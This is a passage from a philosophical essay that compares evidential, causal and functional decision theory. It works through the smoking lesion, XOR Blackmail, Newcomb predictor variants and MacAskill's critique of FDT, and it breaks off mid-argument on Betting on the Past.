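Still, an unusual case might be enough to refute a theory. Schwarz considers some in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, his comments on a chapter of Ahmed's book. The tickle defence assumes that the lesion works by causing a desire and that the agent knows what she desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the lesion instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, even if succeeding is, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this answer but doubts the assumption that the agent knows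 what she desires.

### Knowing logic and knowing one's own desires

Decision theory requires an agent to choose whatever is best according to her beliefs and desires. Schwarz points out that she can do this without knowing what they are, just as a person can walk without knowing which muscles she is using. Ahmed suggests that an agent who did not know about her desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating. Schwarz replies that the discovery comes too late. If she is already certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be further bad news.

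Schwarz's version of the case has a gene instead of a lesion. People with the gene want to smoke so badly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both, while people without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it. She slightly prefers to smoke and strongly prefers not to get cancer. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would show that she lacks it, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not completely sure that the case is coherent, but he thinks that if it is, it is a problem for EDT.

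Logical omniscience would not give this agent the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires. She would know which act follows from every possible combination of beliefs and desires, but not which combination is hers. Whether she craves cigarettes is a contingent fact about her nervous system, so she cannot deduce it from logic alone. Self-knowledge also does not require logical omniscience, since someone who can barely add may be perfectly aware of a craving.

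Logical omniscience matters if the agent fully knows her desires, credences and decision procedure, because she can then deduce what she will do. The tickle defence does not need her to know this, and her knowing it brings back the problem of acts with probability zero. An evidential decision theorist could again take conditional probability as basic, or allow a small chance that the agent slips. EDT again recommends smoking as long as slips are no more common among people with the lesion than among people without it.

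### When the lesion changes the decision

Another difficulty with the usual story is that if everyone follows EDT and EDT recommends abstaining, nobody smokes, so it is unclear where the correlation between smoking and the lesion comes from. Schwarz's version avoids this, because people with the gene have different desires and can smoke while following EDT. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* includes the objection that if the lesion instead affects people's reasoning, the question is ill-defined, since the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies. A comment in *Counterfactuals smoking lesion vs Newcomb's* argues that one cannot ask what a mathematically specified decision theory would do if it had the lesion, because adding a tendency to smoke makes it a different procedure. The commenter still thinks it reasonable to look for theories that can handle uncertainty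 about one's own mind, because people face it all the time.

Murder Lesion, a case of James Joyce's, makes this difficulty more pressing. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred. Killing him would improve life in her country, but shooting and missing would make him much crueler. A fifth of the population has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% would shoot, and they always miss. Of people without it, 10% would shoot, and they always hit. Soares and Levinstein use these payoffs:

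| | Has the lesion | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots | −30 | 10 |
| Does not shoot | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. On EDT, shooting is therefore worth 2/3 × −30 + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, so EDT recommends not shooting. On CDT, the agent's initial 20% credence that she has the lesion makes shooting worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she should also become more confident that she has the lesion, which lowers the expected value of shooting. On Joyce's version of CDT, her deliberation settles when her credence in the lesion is 25%, because both options are then worth 0. Soares and Levinstein object that even if shooting were almost perfectly correlated with the lesion, CDT agents would still shoot a quarter of the time and average −7.5, when they could have guaranteed themselves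 0 by not shooting.

Soares and Levinstein argue that FDT avoids this trouble, despite its similarity to CDT. Simply replacing the act with the output of FDT in the causal graph would produce an arrow from the lesion to that output, but they argue that there can be no such arrow. Once the agent's credences, desires and graph are given, the output of the FDT function is a matter of mathematics, and a lesion cannot change it. If the lesion makes people more likely to shoot, it must affect something else, and the story does not specify what.

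They suggest one way to complete the story. With probability y, a built-in reflex determines whether the agent shoots, and otherwise she does what FDT recommends. People with the lesion are more likely to have a reflex to shoot, and people without it are more likely to have a reflex to abstain. FDT's recommendation makes a difference only when the reflex is not in control, and in those cases the lesion is no more common than in the population as a whole. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds:

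(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This is positive unless the reflex is always in control, so FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but only because many of them shoot by reflex.

The completed story does not quite fit the original figures. If everyone followed FDT whenever their reflexes allowed it, the shooting rates for people with and without the lesion would add up to 2 − y, which is at least 1, but in Joyce's story they add up to 0.9. Most people would therefore have to follow some other theory, or the figures would have to change. This mismatch supports the complaint that lesion cases are hard to describe consistently, though it does not undermine the calculation.

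A CDT agent who accepted the completed story would also shoot. Because the lesion bypasses her reasoning, her decision to shoot gives her no evidence that she has it, so she can keep using the initial 20%. Whether CDT and FDT agree about Murder Lesion depends on how the lesion works, which an agent could not discover by logic alone.

Whether CDT and FDT agree about lesion cases may also depend on how one repairs FDT for an omniscient agent. Suppose the lesion affects which decision program a person's brain runs. If FDT uses a small graph with no link between the lesion and the function's output, it still recommends shooting. The evidential repair, like EDT, recommends not shooting, because learning that her brain runs a program that shoots would be evidence that she has the lesion.

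### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Levinstein prefer to criticize EDT with XOR Blackmail, a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised and named after the logical operation that means "exactly one of these is true". They prefer it to the smoking lesion because the smoking lesion works only if the agent is unsure of her own desires, and because it is vulnerable to the tickle defence.

The agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, then sends her a letter. He writes that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. Should she pay?

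If she pays, she can be almost certain that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying $1,000 rather than losing $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, since paying has no effect on whether there are termites and leaves her $1,000 poorer either way.

FDT recommends refusing too. The agent's decision function affects what the predictor does, as in Newcomb's problem, but it only affects when he sends the letter. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor is never wrong:

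| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if she gets the letter | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuses if she gets the letter | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

People who pay get the letter when they don't have termites, so for them it is good news about the house. But they have termites just as often as people who refuse, so paying for this news doesn't make them any safer. Soares and Levinstein calculate the values slightly differently, charging a payer the $1,000 whether or not she gets a letter, and reach the same conclusion.

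The tickle defence does not help here, because the correlation does not come from a common cause. Termites do not make people more or less inclined to pay, and the correlation appears only once the letter arrives, because its arrival depends on both the termites and the prediction. However well the agent knows her own desires, an honest letter still implies that she has termites if and only if she refuses. Logical omniscience does not help either if she is unsure which program her brain runs. EDT would still recommend paying, and CDT and FDT would still recommend refusing.

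Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail makes EDT look bad, but they offer a case they consider better, which involves no expert predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a red or green light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John now sees a red light, doesn't know which round he is in, and is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light makes torture 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red because he paid in the first round, so it is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails. In a version that avoids some disputes about memory loss, the probability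 of torture if he pays is about 87%.

EDT therefore tells John to pay, even though people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who do not. CDT and FDT both tell him to keep his dollar, since neither his act nor his decision procedure affects the coin. He is unsure only about two empirical matters, how the coin landed and which round he is in.

### Robots that don't know what they want

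An EDT agent could avoid paying in XOR Blackmail by being updateless. Before any letter arrives, she would see that a policy of paying costs money and does not make termites less likely. Demski had regarded XOR Blackmail as the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, so he looked for a case that even updateless EDT would get wrong. He returned to the smoking lesion, whose usual form he considers ill-posed, and tried to repair it.

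His version is about robots, half of which like smoking. The smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, the others value it at −1, and all of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot uses its desires to calculate which act is best, but the part of it that holds its beliefs has no access to those desires or to the calculation, which rules out the tickle defence.

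CDT smoke-lovers smoke, and so do FDT smoke-lovers, because the hunter has a list and does not model anyone's decisions. What EDT smoke-lovers should do depends on what the others do. If they all smoked, smoking would be a sign of imminent destruction and they should stop. If they all abstained, smoking would not be a sign of destruction and they should start. Suppose that robots who don't like smoking do it 1% of the time by accident. The smoke-lovers' behavior is then stable when they smoke about 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for a robot that abstains, and this extra 10% chance of losing 100 exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. So EDT smoke-lovers almost always give up a harmless pleasure, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Being updateless does not help, because the problem looks the same from any earlier point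 of view.

These robots could be logically omniscient, because their ignorance is about which program they run. Demski admits that they are badly designed and says he would like an example without this flaw. Another case suggests that this sort of ignorance can hurt CDT agents too. A magic sword helps good people do heroic things but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A good person values the first outcome at 10 and the second at −90. Evil people care nothing for heroism and hate itching, so they have no reason to take the sword. If a good person doesn't know that she is good, then under CDT she should leave the sword alone unless she is more than 90% confident that she is good. FDT presumably agrees, since her decision does not make her good or evil. Under EDT she should take it, because only a good person would, and she gains 10. The person who proposed the example thinks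 CDT's advice is right, given how little she knows about herself. A human in her position might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroic deeds and conclude that she is good, which is the tickle defence again, except that here the tickle helps the CDT agent.

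## Physical predictors

A predictor could be like a twin, which computes the agent's decision function, or like a lesion, which doesn't. This depends on how she makes her predictions, which the usual form of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. But she might also predict choices quite well from a brain scan, a record of past behavior, or a fact about a group the agent belongs to. CDT recommends taking both boxes whichever method she uses, as long as the choice has no effect on anything the agent cares about beyond the boxes taken. FDT's recommendation depends heavily on the method, and EDT's sometimes does too.

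### Methods of prediction

One way to predict the agent's choice is to run a copy of the program that her brain runs. A logically omniscient agent may not know which program that is, or whether the copy is accurate. Her choice is evidence about the program, and therefore about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking one box. FDT does too, if she has a small graph of the kind described earlier or some other repair.

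The copy also has to receive the same inputs as the agent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to MacAskill, Schwarz and other critics of FDT, describes an agent who can tell whether she is inside the predictor's simulation. She would do best to take one box if she is simulated and both if she is real, which would get her $1,001,000. She could not work out by logic alone whether the boxes in front of her are real, so logical omniscience would not be enough to give her this ability.

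A predictor could use a brain scan in two ways. She might read the agent's program from the scan and calculate its output, which is much like running a copy. Or she might look for a feature that merely correlates with two-boxing, such as an unusually thick patch of cortex. In the second case, as with the predictor who tests for a gene, FDT recommends taking both boxes, while an EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the feature takes one.

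EDT's advice changes if an omniscient agent learns which program her brain runs. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that her hand slips and she does the opposite of what the program outputs, and that the predictor can't foresee slips. The agent knows what her program outputs, so she also knows what the predictor probably predicted. Doing the opposite would only be evidence of a slip. The second box is therefore equally likely to be full whatever she does, and EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. (If her program follows EDT, she can deduce that it outputs "two boxes" and that the second box is probably empty.) FDT still recommends taking only the second box, because it intervenes on the program's output. So EDT and FDT disagree about a predictor who runs a copy of the agent, but only when the agent knows a lot about herself. This argument is a version of the tickle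 defense, in which the agent knows about a craving rather than a program.

Suppose that the predictor fills the second box if and only if the agent took one box last time. If the agent remembers her last choice, she already knows what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she has forgotten, her present choice is evidence of her earlier one, and EDT recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking both in either case, unless there will be another round. Then taking one box this round costs her $1,000 but causes her to gain $1,000,000 next round, so CDT also recommends taking one.

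FDT's advice about this predictor is less clear. The earlier choice was an output of the same function, but perhaps for a different input, since the agent had different memories then. If memory loss has made her inputs exactly the same as before, one output accounts for both choices, and FDT recommends taking one box. Otherwise, she needs to know whether a different output in today's situation would mean a different output in last year's. Schwarz thinks FDT leaves this question, among others, unanswered.

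The table adds a predictor who goes by nationality:

| Predictor's method | What an omniscient agent may not know | What links choice and prediction | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy, or reads the program from a scan | Which program her brain runs | The program | One box, unless she learns her program | Two | One |
| Scans for a telltale feature | Whether she has it | A common cause | One | Two | Two |
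| Checks past choices she has forgotten | What she chose | Her lasting habits | One | Two | One if the inputs were the same, otherwise disputed |
| Checks past choices she remembers | Whether the predictor misread the record | Nothing, given the record | Two | Two | Disputed |
| Goes by a nationality she doesn't know | Her nationality | A common cause | One | Two | Two |
| Goes by a nationality she knows | Whether the predictor got it right | Nothing, given her nationality | Two | Two | Two |

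### Scots and English

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT recommends taking both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, because a predictor rarely needs to run the agent's algorithm or anything like it. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favorite color and that he will struggle to leave it behind. Her predictions only have to be better than chance. MacAskill thinks this is a serious problem for FDT, since the intuition that one should take one box was supposed to be a main reason for accepting FDT.

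Suppose, in the Scottish case, that half the population is Scottish, that 90% of Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and that the predictor fills the second box only for Scots. The predictor is then right 90% of the time. But an agent who knows she is English also knows that her second box is empty, so, as a commenter under the *Critique* points out, her probability of getting a million if she takes one box is zero. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth nothing to her and taking both is worth $1,000. If she knows she is Scottish, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Her nationality screens off her choice from the prediction, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes.

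MacAskill is right about what FDT recommends here, but his example doesn't show that an agent who follows FDT ends up with less money than they would by following some other theory. An English agent can't get the million by taking one box, just as the man in Nozick's example can't choose his father by choosing a career.

The theories disagree if the agent doesn't know her nationality. Suppose she grew up in an orphanage abroad that lost its records, and that she is otherwise typical of the population. Then:

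P(Scottish | one box) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(Scottish | two boxes) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| FDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box, and would do so even if the correlation were much weaker. If 50.1% of Scots and 49.9% of the English took one box, EDT would value taking one box at $501,000 and taking both at $500,000. CDT and FDT leave her credence that she is Scottish at one half, because neither her act nor her decision function affects where she was born. All of this can be true even if she knows every logical truth.

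These figures have the same weakness as those in the smoking lesion. Most people know their nationality, and all three theories tell such people to take both boxes, so the Scots who take one box must be following some other theory or making a mistake. *Pragmatic FDT* suggests that they mistakenly think the predictor is cleverer than she is. It adds that Scots who realize this will get the best result, because they will take both boxes when the predictor expects them to take one. Presumably this would work only until the predictor updated her statistics.

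The statistics might also depend partly on the agent's decision function. Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's essay, imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this has something to do with why they and the agent take two boxes. If the agent supposes that her function returns "one box", she should perhaps suppose that these people take one box too. Whether this changes FDT's recommendation depends on how the other Scots choose. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots if most Scots take one box, and that ten people in a group of 100 Scots read the fairy tale. If 45 of the other 90 take one box, the ten decide the majority, and FDT would recommend one box. If 80 of the others take one box, the ten make no difference, and FDT would recommend two.

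One commenter thinks FDT might recommend one box if Scots are known for following FDT. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends two, arguing that the predictor responds to the agent's algorithm, not the agent's decision. The answer probably depends on how the predictor came to believe that Scots take one box. If she learned it by watching them, the commenter seems to be right. As Schwarz explains, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes means supposing that every FDT agent in history took two, so the predictor would have seen Scots take two and left their opaque box empty. But if she follows a fixed rule that she would have followed whatever Scots did, the agent should take both boxes.

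### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

Demski has some sympathy with MacAskill's complaint. He thinks that FDT probably recommends two boxes more often than its supporters would like, and says that some simple formal models of it do so in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. But he denies that they should want to take one box in every Newcomb problem. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones. In an evidential problem, the agent's choice is evidence about something that she doesn't cause. In a functional problem, something that she doesn't cause depends on the output of her decision function. A problem can be of both kinds, one or neither:

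| | The prediction depends on her decision function | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is evidence about the second box | The predictor runs a copy and the box is opaque | The predictor goes by a nationality the agent doesn't know |
| Her choice isn't evidence about it | The predictor runs a copy and the box is transparent | The predictor goes by a nationality the agent knows |

The smoking lesion belongs in the same cell as the unknown nationality, with cancer in place of the box. EDT disagrees with CDT in the top row, and FDT disagrees with CDT in the left column. A logically omniscient agent can still be unsure about something in every cell, so these disagreements don't depend on logical uncertainty.

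MacAskill considers this answer and objects that it removes much of FDT's original motivation. He thinks people's reasons for favoring one box don't depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method. This may be true of people whose only argument is that one-boxers end up richer. But in the invented population above, one-boxers are richer only because most of them are Scottish, much as abstainers did better than smokers only because fewer of them had the craving. Someone who finds this a poor reason to take one box, but still wants to take one box when the predictor has a copy of her, needs a distinction like Demski's.

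The distinction is only useful if we can tell which predictors belong in the left-hand column, and FDT's supporters are not entirely clear about this. Soares and Levinstein imagine that Death tries to meet an agent in whichever city she will be in tomorrow, which he looks up in an appointment book without needing to know anything about how she thinks. They argue that if the book is reliable, its contents still depend on how her decision procedure behaves. Elsewhere they describe a predictor who uses only eye color, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, and say that a blue-eyed FDT agent should take two as well. But if eye color is just as good a guide to everyone else's choices, this predictor is also right 99% of the time, so that sort of reliability can't be what makes a prediction depend on a decision function.

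Whether the predictor gets unusual people right seems more relevant. A predictor who goes by eye color, and expects blue-eyed people to take both boxes, is wrong about every blue-eyed person who takes one. A predictor who runs accurate copies of people is right about them too. An agent could check for this difference by looking at the predictor's past mistakes, without any theory of impossible suppositions. This wouldn't always settle the matter. If a hidden gene almost completely determined people's choices, for example, there would be very few exceptions to check. But the information the agent lacked would at least be ordinary and empirical.

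Even if MacAskill is right that most possible methods of prediction don't involve the agent's algorithm, it doesn't follow that an FDT agent would usually take two boxes. She may not know which method the predictor used. Let m be her credence that the predictor ran a copy of her, with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the prediction has nothing to do with her decision function. Then:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = m × 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000

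This is positive if m is greater than about 0.00102. With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, an FDT agent should take one box unless she is about 99.9% sure the predictor used some other method. But if she knows the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, MacAskill's claim about her still holds.

Similar arithmetic makes one verdict in *Pragmatic FDT* look doubtful. The paper says that an agent should usually take two boxes when the predictor is a shrewd human with a good gut sense of who will take one box. It accepts that there is a real connection between the agent's decision process and the predictor's guess, but argues that gut instinct is limited. Yet even if the guess is only 51% likely to be right, whichever output the agent's function returns, returning "one box" makes a full box two percentage points more likely, which is worth $20,000 and costs $1,000. Taking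 two boxes makes sense only if the predictor is sensing something that the agent's decision wouldn't change, such as how crafty she is in general.

FDT's advice may seem less natural when the predictor is this bad. Schwarz says that if a box is empty and nothing the agent does can affect it, the ordinary answer to "what would happen if she took only that box?" is that she would get an empty box. He agrees with Terry Horgan that a highly reliable predictor makes another reading available, on which she would get a million because the prediction would have been different. But he thinks the first reading is much more salient when the predictor is less reliable. This is a claim about ordinary English, which FDT doesn't have to follow, but it may help explain why many people find it easier to take one box against a nearly perfect predictor than against a shrewd friend.

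### From lesion to predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendations depend too much on small differences. Suppose that a physical condition, S, makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to appear in their second box. This is like the smoking lesion, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that another person examines the agent, sees that S will make her take one box, and puts the money there for that reason. Since someone is now making a prediction, MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking one box. He finds it arbitrary that the recommendation should depend on whether the causal chain from S to the money runs through a person. He also asks what happens if that person doesn't understand what she is doing, or only partly understands it.

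A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that FDT wouldn't change its recommendation here. In the simplest graph of the story, S comes before the agent's decision in both versions, and no output of the agent's function would change S. The other person only passes on information about S, like a doctor reading the results of a genetic test. This seems to answer the first version of the argument, because FDT doesn't treat a prediction differently just because a person makes it.

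MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. He imagines a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a predictor that models the agent's decision. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start and one at the end, so somewhere in the series a tiny physical change must reverse its recommendation. Several commenters reply that every theory that tells an agent to choose the best option has such switching points. For example, if a hotel gradually raises its price, a traveler will at some point switch to another. Demski adds that a slight change in a coin's bias can also reverse CDT's recommendation, if the coin toss determines which of two causal structures the agent is in.

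MacAskill's example differs somewhat from these. When the traveler switches hotels, the two are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which she chooses. But if dependence on a decision function is all or nothing, the values in MacAskill's series jump along with the ranking. Suppose the predictor at the end of the series is 99% accurate. Under FDT, taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one just before the crucial change, and taking one is worth $979,000 more than taking two just after it.

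An FDT agent can avoid the jump if dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the probability that the box would contain the million if her function returned "one box", minus the probability if it returned "two boxes". The advantage of taking one box is then d × $1,000,000 − $1,000. As S becomes more like a predictor, d could rise gradually from 0 to 0.98. The advice would change when d reached 0.001, where both options are equally good, as they are for the traveler.

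This requires a way to measure d for things that resemble the agent's algorithm only slightly, and Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of similarity between functions. CDT's version of the problem is easier. If a wire connecting a button to a box slowly corrodes, the chance that pressing the button will open the box falls gradually, and one could measure that chance by pressing the button many times.

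Logical omniscience doesn't remove the objection. Even if an agent knew exactly how S works and what every program outputs, she would still have to decide how much a crude model of her changes when she supposes that her own function gives a different output. The same problem arises for the twins whose programs differ in one line.

### Which algorithm a machine is running

MacAskill's last objection to this part of FDT is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. When the first displays 7,336, the second displays −7,336. If a minus sign in the foreign country means that a number is positive, the two calculators compute the same thing in different notation. If it has its usual meaning, the foreign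 calculator computes the sum and then negates it. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which of these it is doing. Whether a simulation runs the agent's algorithm would similarly depend on how we interpret its symbols, and FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and two on another.

The usual reply is that it doesn't matter whether the algorithms are the same, as long as one could translate between them. A commenter imagines that the agent outputs "two-box" while her French simulation outputs "deux boîtes". *Pragmatic FDT* develops this idea by calling two functions f and g equivalent if some relabeling r of inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

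r(f(x)) = g(r(x))

For the calculators, the relabeling r keeps the inputs the same and reverses the sign of the outputs. It need not cover everything the calculators can do. One might have a key that the other lacks, and jumping up and down on the first may have no counterpart for the second. The relabeling also treats many physical states as one, so every way of picking up both boxes counts as two-boxing.

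Another, simpler answer to the example is that, on either interpretation, the foreign display would be different if the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 were different, which is all that subjunctive dependence requires. If the display controls whether a million dollars goes into a box, we can trace the steps from the sum to the money without deciding what the minus sign means.

But flexible relabeling creates the opposite problem, because too many things may then count as running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill says that on most accounts of computation, a physical process implements an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and there can be a great many such mappings. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then under FDT she would have to suppose that the economy would be different if she took two boxes, even though that difference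 is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

*Pragmatic FDT* answers that an agent should consider only matches she can exploit. She follows CDT unless she finds a match that lets her do better. Nobody has proposed a plausible way for her to profit from a match between her brain and the economy. The advice is sensible, but it may be circular. To know whether she can exploit a match, she has to know whether the economy would change if her output did, and she was supposed to learn that from the match.

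A better restriction might require the match to hold for inputs the system never received. A working calculator would have given the right answer to sums that nobody typed in. A pairing of an agent's past choices with past movements in share prices would probably fail the next time she made a choice. Whether a match meets this restriction is an ordinary question about how physical things behave in different circumstances, so a logically omniscient agent could investigate it. The restriction would rule out most accidental matches, though perhaps not every unwanted one.

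Demski accepts that indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT, but doesn't think it is unique to FDT. He says he already needs facts about which computations are running to reason about which of several observers he might be. He also thinks that whether an animal is suffering depends on the computations in its brain, and that any account on which almost everything runs almost every algorithm must be wrong. He adds that Bayesians already accept that a problem doesn't determine a unique set of probabilities, so they might accept the same about logical dependencies, although he admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

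Some of this would persuade only people who share his view of the mind. Someone who thinks suffering depends on biology doesn't need to know which algorithm a brain runs to know whether it is in pain. And the comparison with probabilities may not reassure someone deciding how many boxes to take if two equally reasonable graphs imply opposite choices.

Logical omniscience would make it easier to tell whether two functions match. Given complete descriptions of both, whether a relabeling turns one into the other is a mathematical question, so an omniscient agent would know the answer. She would also know of countless matches that a limited agent would never notice. *Pragmatic FDT* lets limited agents fall back on CDT when they can't find a useful match. It warns that an agent who assumed she could always find one might run into contradictions, for example if a match existed if and only if she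 couldn't find it. An omniscient agent would notice the useless matches too, so she needs a principle for ignoring them. CDT and EDT agents don't need such a principle, because they can work out what their acts cause, or what they are evidence of, without deciding which algorithm anything runs.

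## Arguments for taking one box that assume no logical uncertainty

Philosophers defended one-boxing long before Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT in 2017. A footnote in *The philosopher's paradox* lists several, starting with Bar-Hillel and Margalit in 1972. They and their opponents mostly used ordinary probability theory, which assumes logical omniscience, so they would have had little to disagree about if logical uncertainty were the source of the dispute. Some of the one-boxers' reasons are quite close to FDT's, though none is the same.

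### Two answers to "what if?"

Suppose an agent took both boxes, the predictor is never wrong, and she left with $1,000. What would have happened if she had taken only one? Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives two answers and says that many people can hear both as true:

1. The predictor would have predicted one box, so she would have got $1,000,000.
2. The predictor would still have predicted two boxes, so she would have got nothing.

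The first answer relies on a "backtracking" conditional, in which a different choice implies that something before it was also different. Terence Horgan, who defended one-boxing in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), pointed out that people can understand the question this way.

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional of the form "if I did this, that would happen". If the agent reads these conditionals in the first way, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. If she reads them in the second way, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, as usual. So a one-boxer and a two-boxer could use the same formula and have the same credences about the world, and disagree only about how to read the conditionals.

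Causal decision theorists need the second reading. Gallow explains that it holds fixed everything except the agent's choice and whatever her choice influences, so it shows what she controls. The first reading concerns what would have had to happen beforehand for her to choose differently. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that, even when the predictor is always right, the causalist has to reject one of two natural statements, "if I took one box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I took two boxes, the predictor would have predicted it". Rejecting one seems doubtful as a claim about English, but a causalist doesn't have to rely on English. Skyrms, for example, stipulated that his conditionals hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence.

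John Martin Fischer thought that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking conditionals and still use the dominance argument. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this doesn't work. The position would be strange, since someone who agrees that she would get a million by taking one box and only a thousand by taking both seems to have agreed that she should take one.

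Horgan's reading recommends taking one box, as FDT does, but doesn't require the agent to suppose anything logically impossible. She only has to imagine that her brain was in a different state when the predictor examined it, which an omniscient agent can do. But she needs a rule for when to backtrack. "If I smoked, that would be because I had the lesion" sounds about as natural as the conditional about the predictor, and it would lead her to give up a harmless pleasure. FDT has such a rule, because it lets the past vary only where it depends on her decision function.

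Schwarz points out a further difference. FDT tells a man to refuse to pay a blackmailer because people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. The benefit comes from scenarios where nobody blackmails him, so he never refuses. No reading of "if he refused" could describe those scenarios, because he refuses in every scenario that fits the phrase.

One might try to justify one-boxing by removing causation from CDT. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2022) proposes evaluating an act by what would probably happen if the agent performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. Suppose someone wants a window broken and sees a rock already flying towards it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the outcome she wants, but the window would break anyway, so she shouldn't bother. Gallow replies that every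 existing version of CDT already implies this, because these theories evaluate acts by what the agent can influence, and she can't influence whether the window breaks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Hedden, with Caspar Hare, among the defenders of one-boxing. But according to Gallow, Hedden's counterfactual decision theory recommends two boxes on the standard reading of its conditionals, and is the theory of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper under a new name. Its formula, like FDT's, doesn't mention causation, but it has the agent suppose a different act, whereas FDT has her suppose a different output of her decision function.

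### Fixing the past or the laws

The second reading faces the earlier puzzle about determinism. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) illustrates it with a reader who might have blinked one more time than she did. If she had, it seems that either the distant past or the laws of nature would have had to be different.

Schwarz describes a case in which this affects what an agent should do. She has strong evidence that L is the true system of laws, that L is deterministic, and that the universe started in the exact state S. She may affirm or deny that L and S are both true, and she only wants to speak truly. Surely she should affirm it. But L and S together entail what she will do, so there are two possibilities:

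| L and S entail that she | If she affirmed | If she denied |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms | She would speak truly | L or S would be false, so she would speak truly |
| Denies | L or S would be false, so she would speak falsely | She would speak falsely |

Affirming and denying are equally good in each row. A logically omniscient agent with complete descriptions of L and S would know which row she was in, since this depends only on what L and S entail, but knowing this wouldn't help her choose.

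Ahmed's case "Betting on the Past" raises the same puzzle. Dominance favors Bet 1, although Suzie expects to lose a dollar by taking it and to win one by taking Bet 2. Gallow examines a version in which P is the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws entail that Suzie takes Bet 2. CDT's recommendation then depends on what would have been different if she had chosen differently.

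Some causalists hold that if Suzie had chosen differently, the past would have been different, though only in microscopic ways. On this view, P would be true if she took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1, so CDT agrees with EDT that she should take Bet 2.

Others, including Lewis, keep the past fixed and imagine a small violation of the actual laws just before the choice. For them it matters whether "the laws" in P means the actual laws or whichever laws would hold. If it means the actual laws, the truth of P doesn't depend on what Suzie does, and the dominance argument for Bet 1 works. If it means whichever laws would hold, she can't take Bet 1 while P is true, so Bet 1 always loses a dollar. Bet 2 would win a dollar if she is in fact going to take it. If she isn't, taking it would require a violation of the laws, P would be false, and she would lose $10. Let c be her credence that she will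 take Bet 2. Then:

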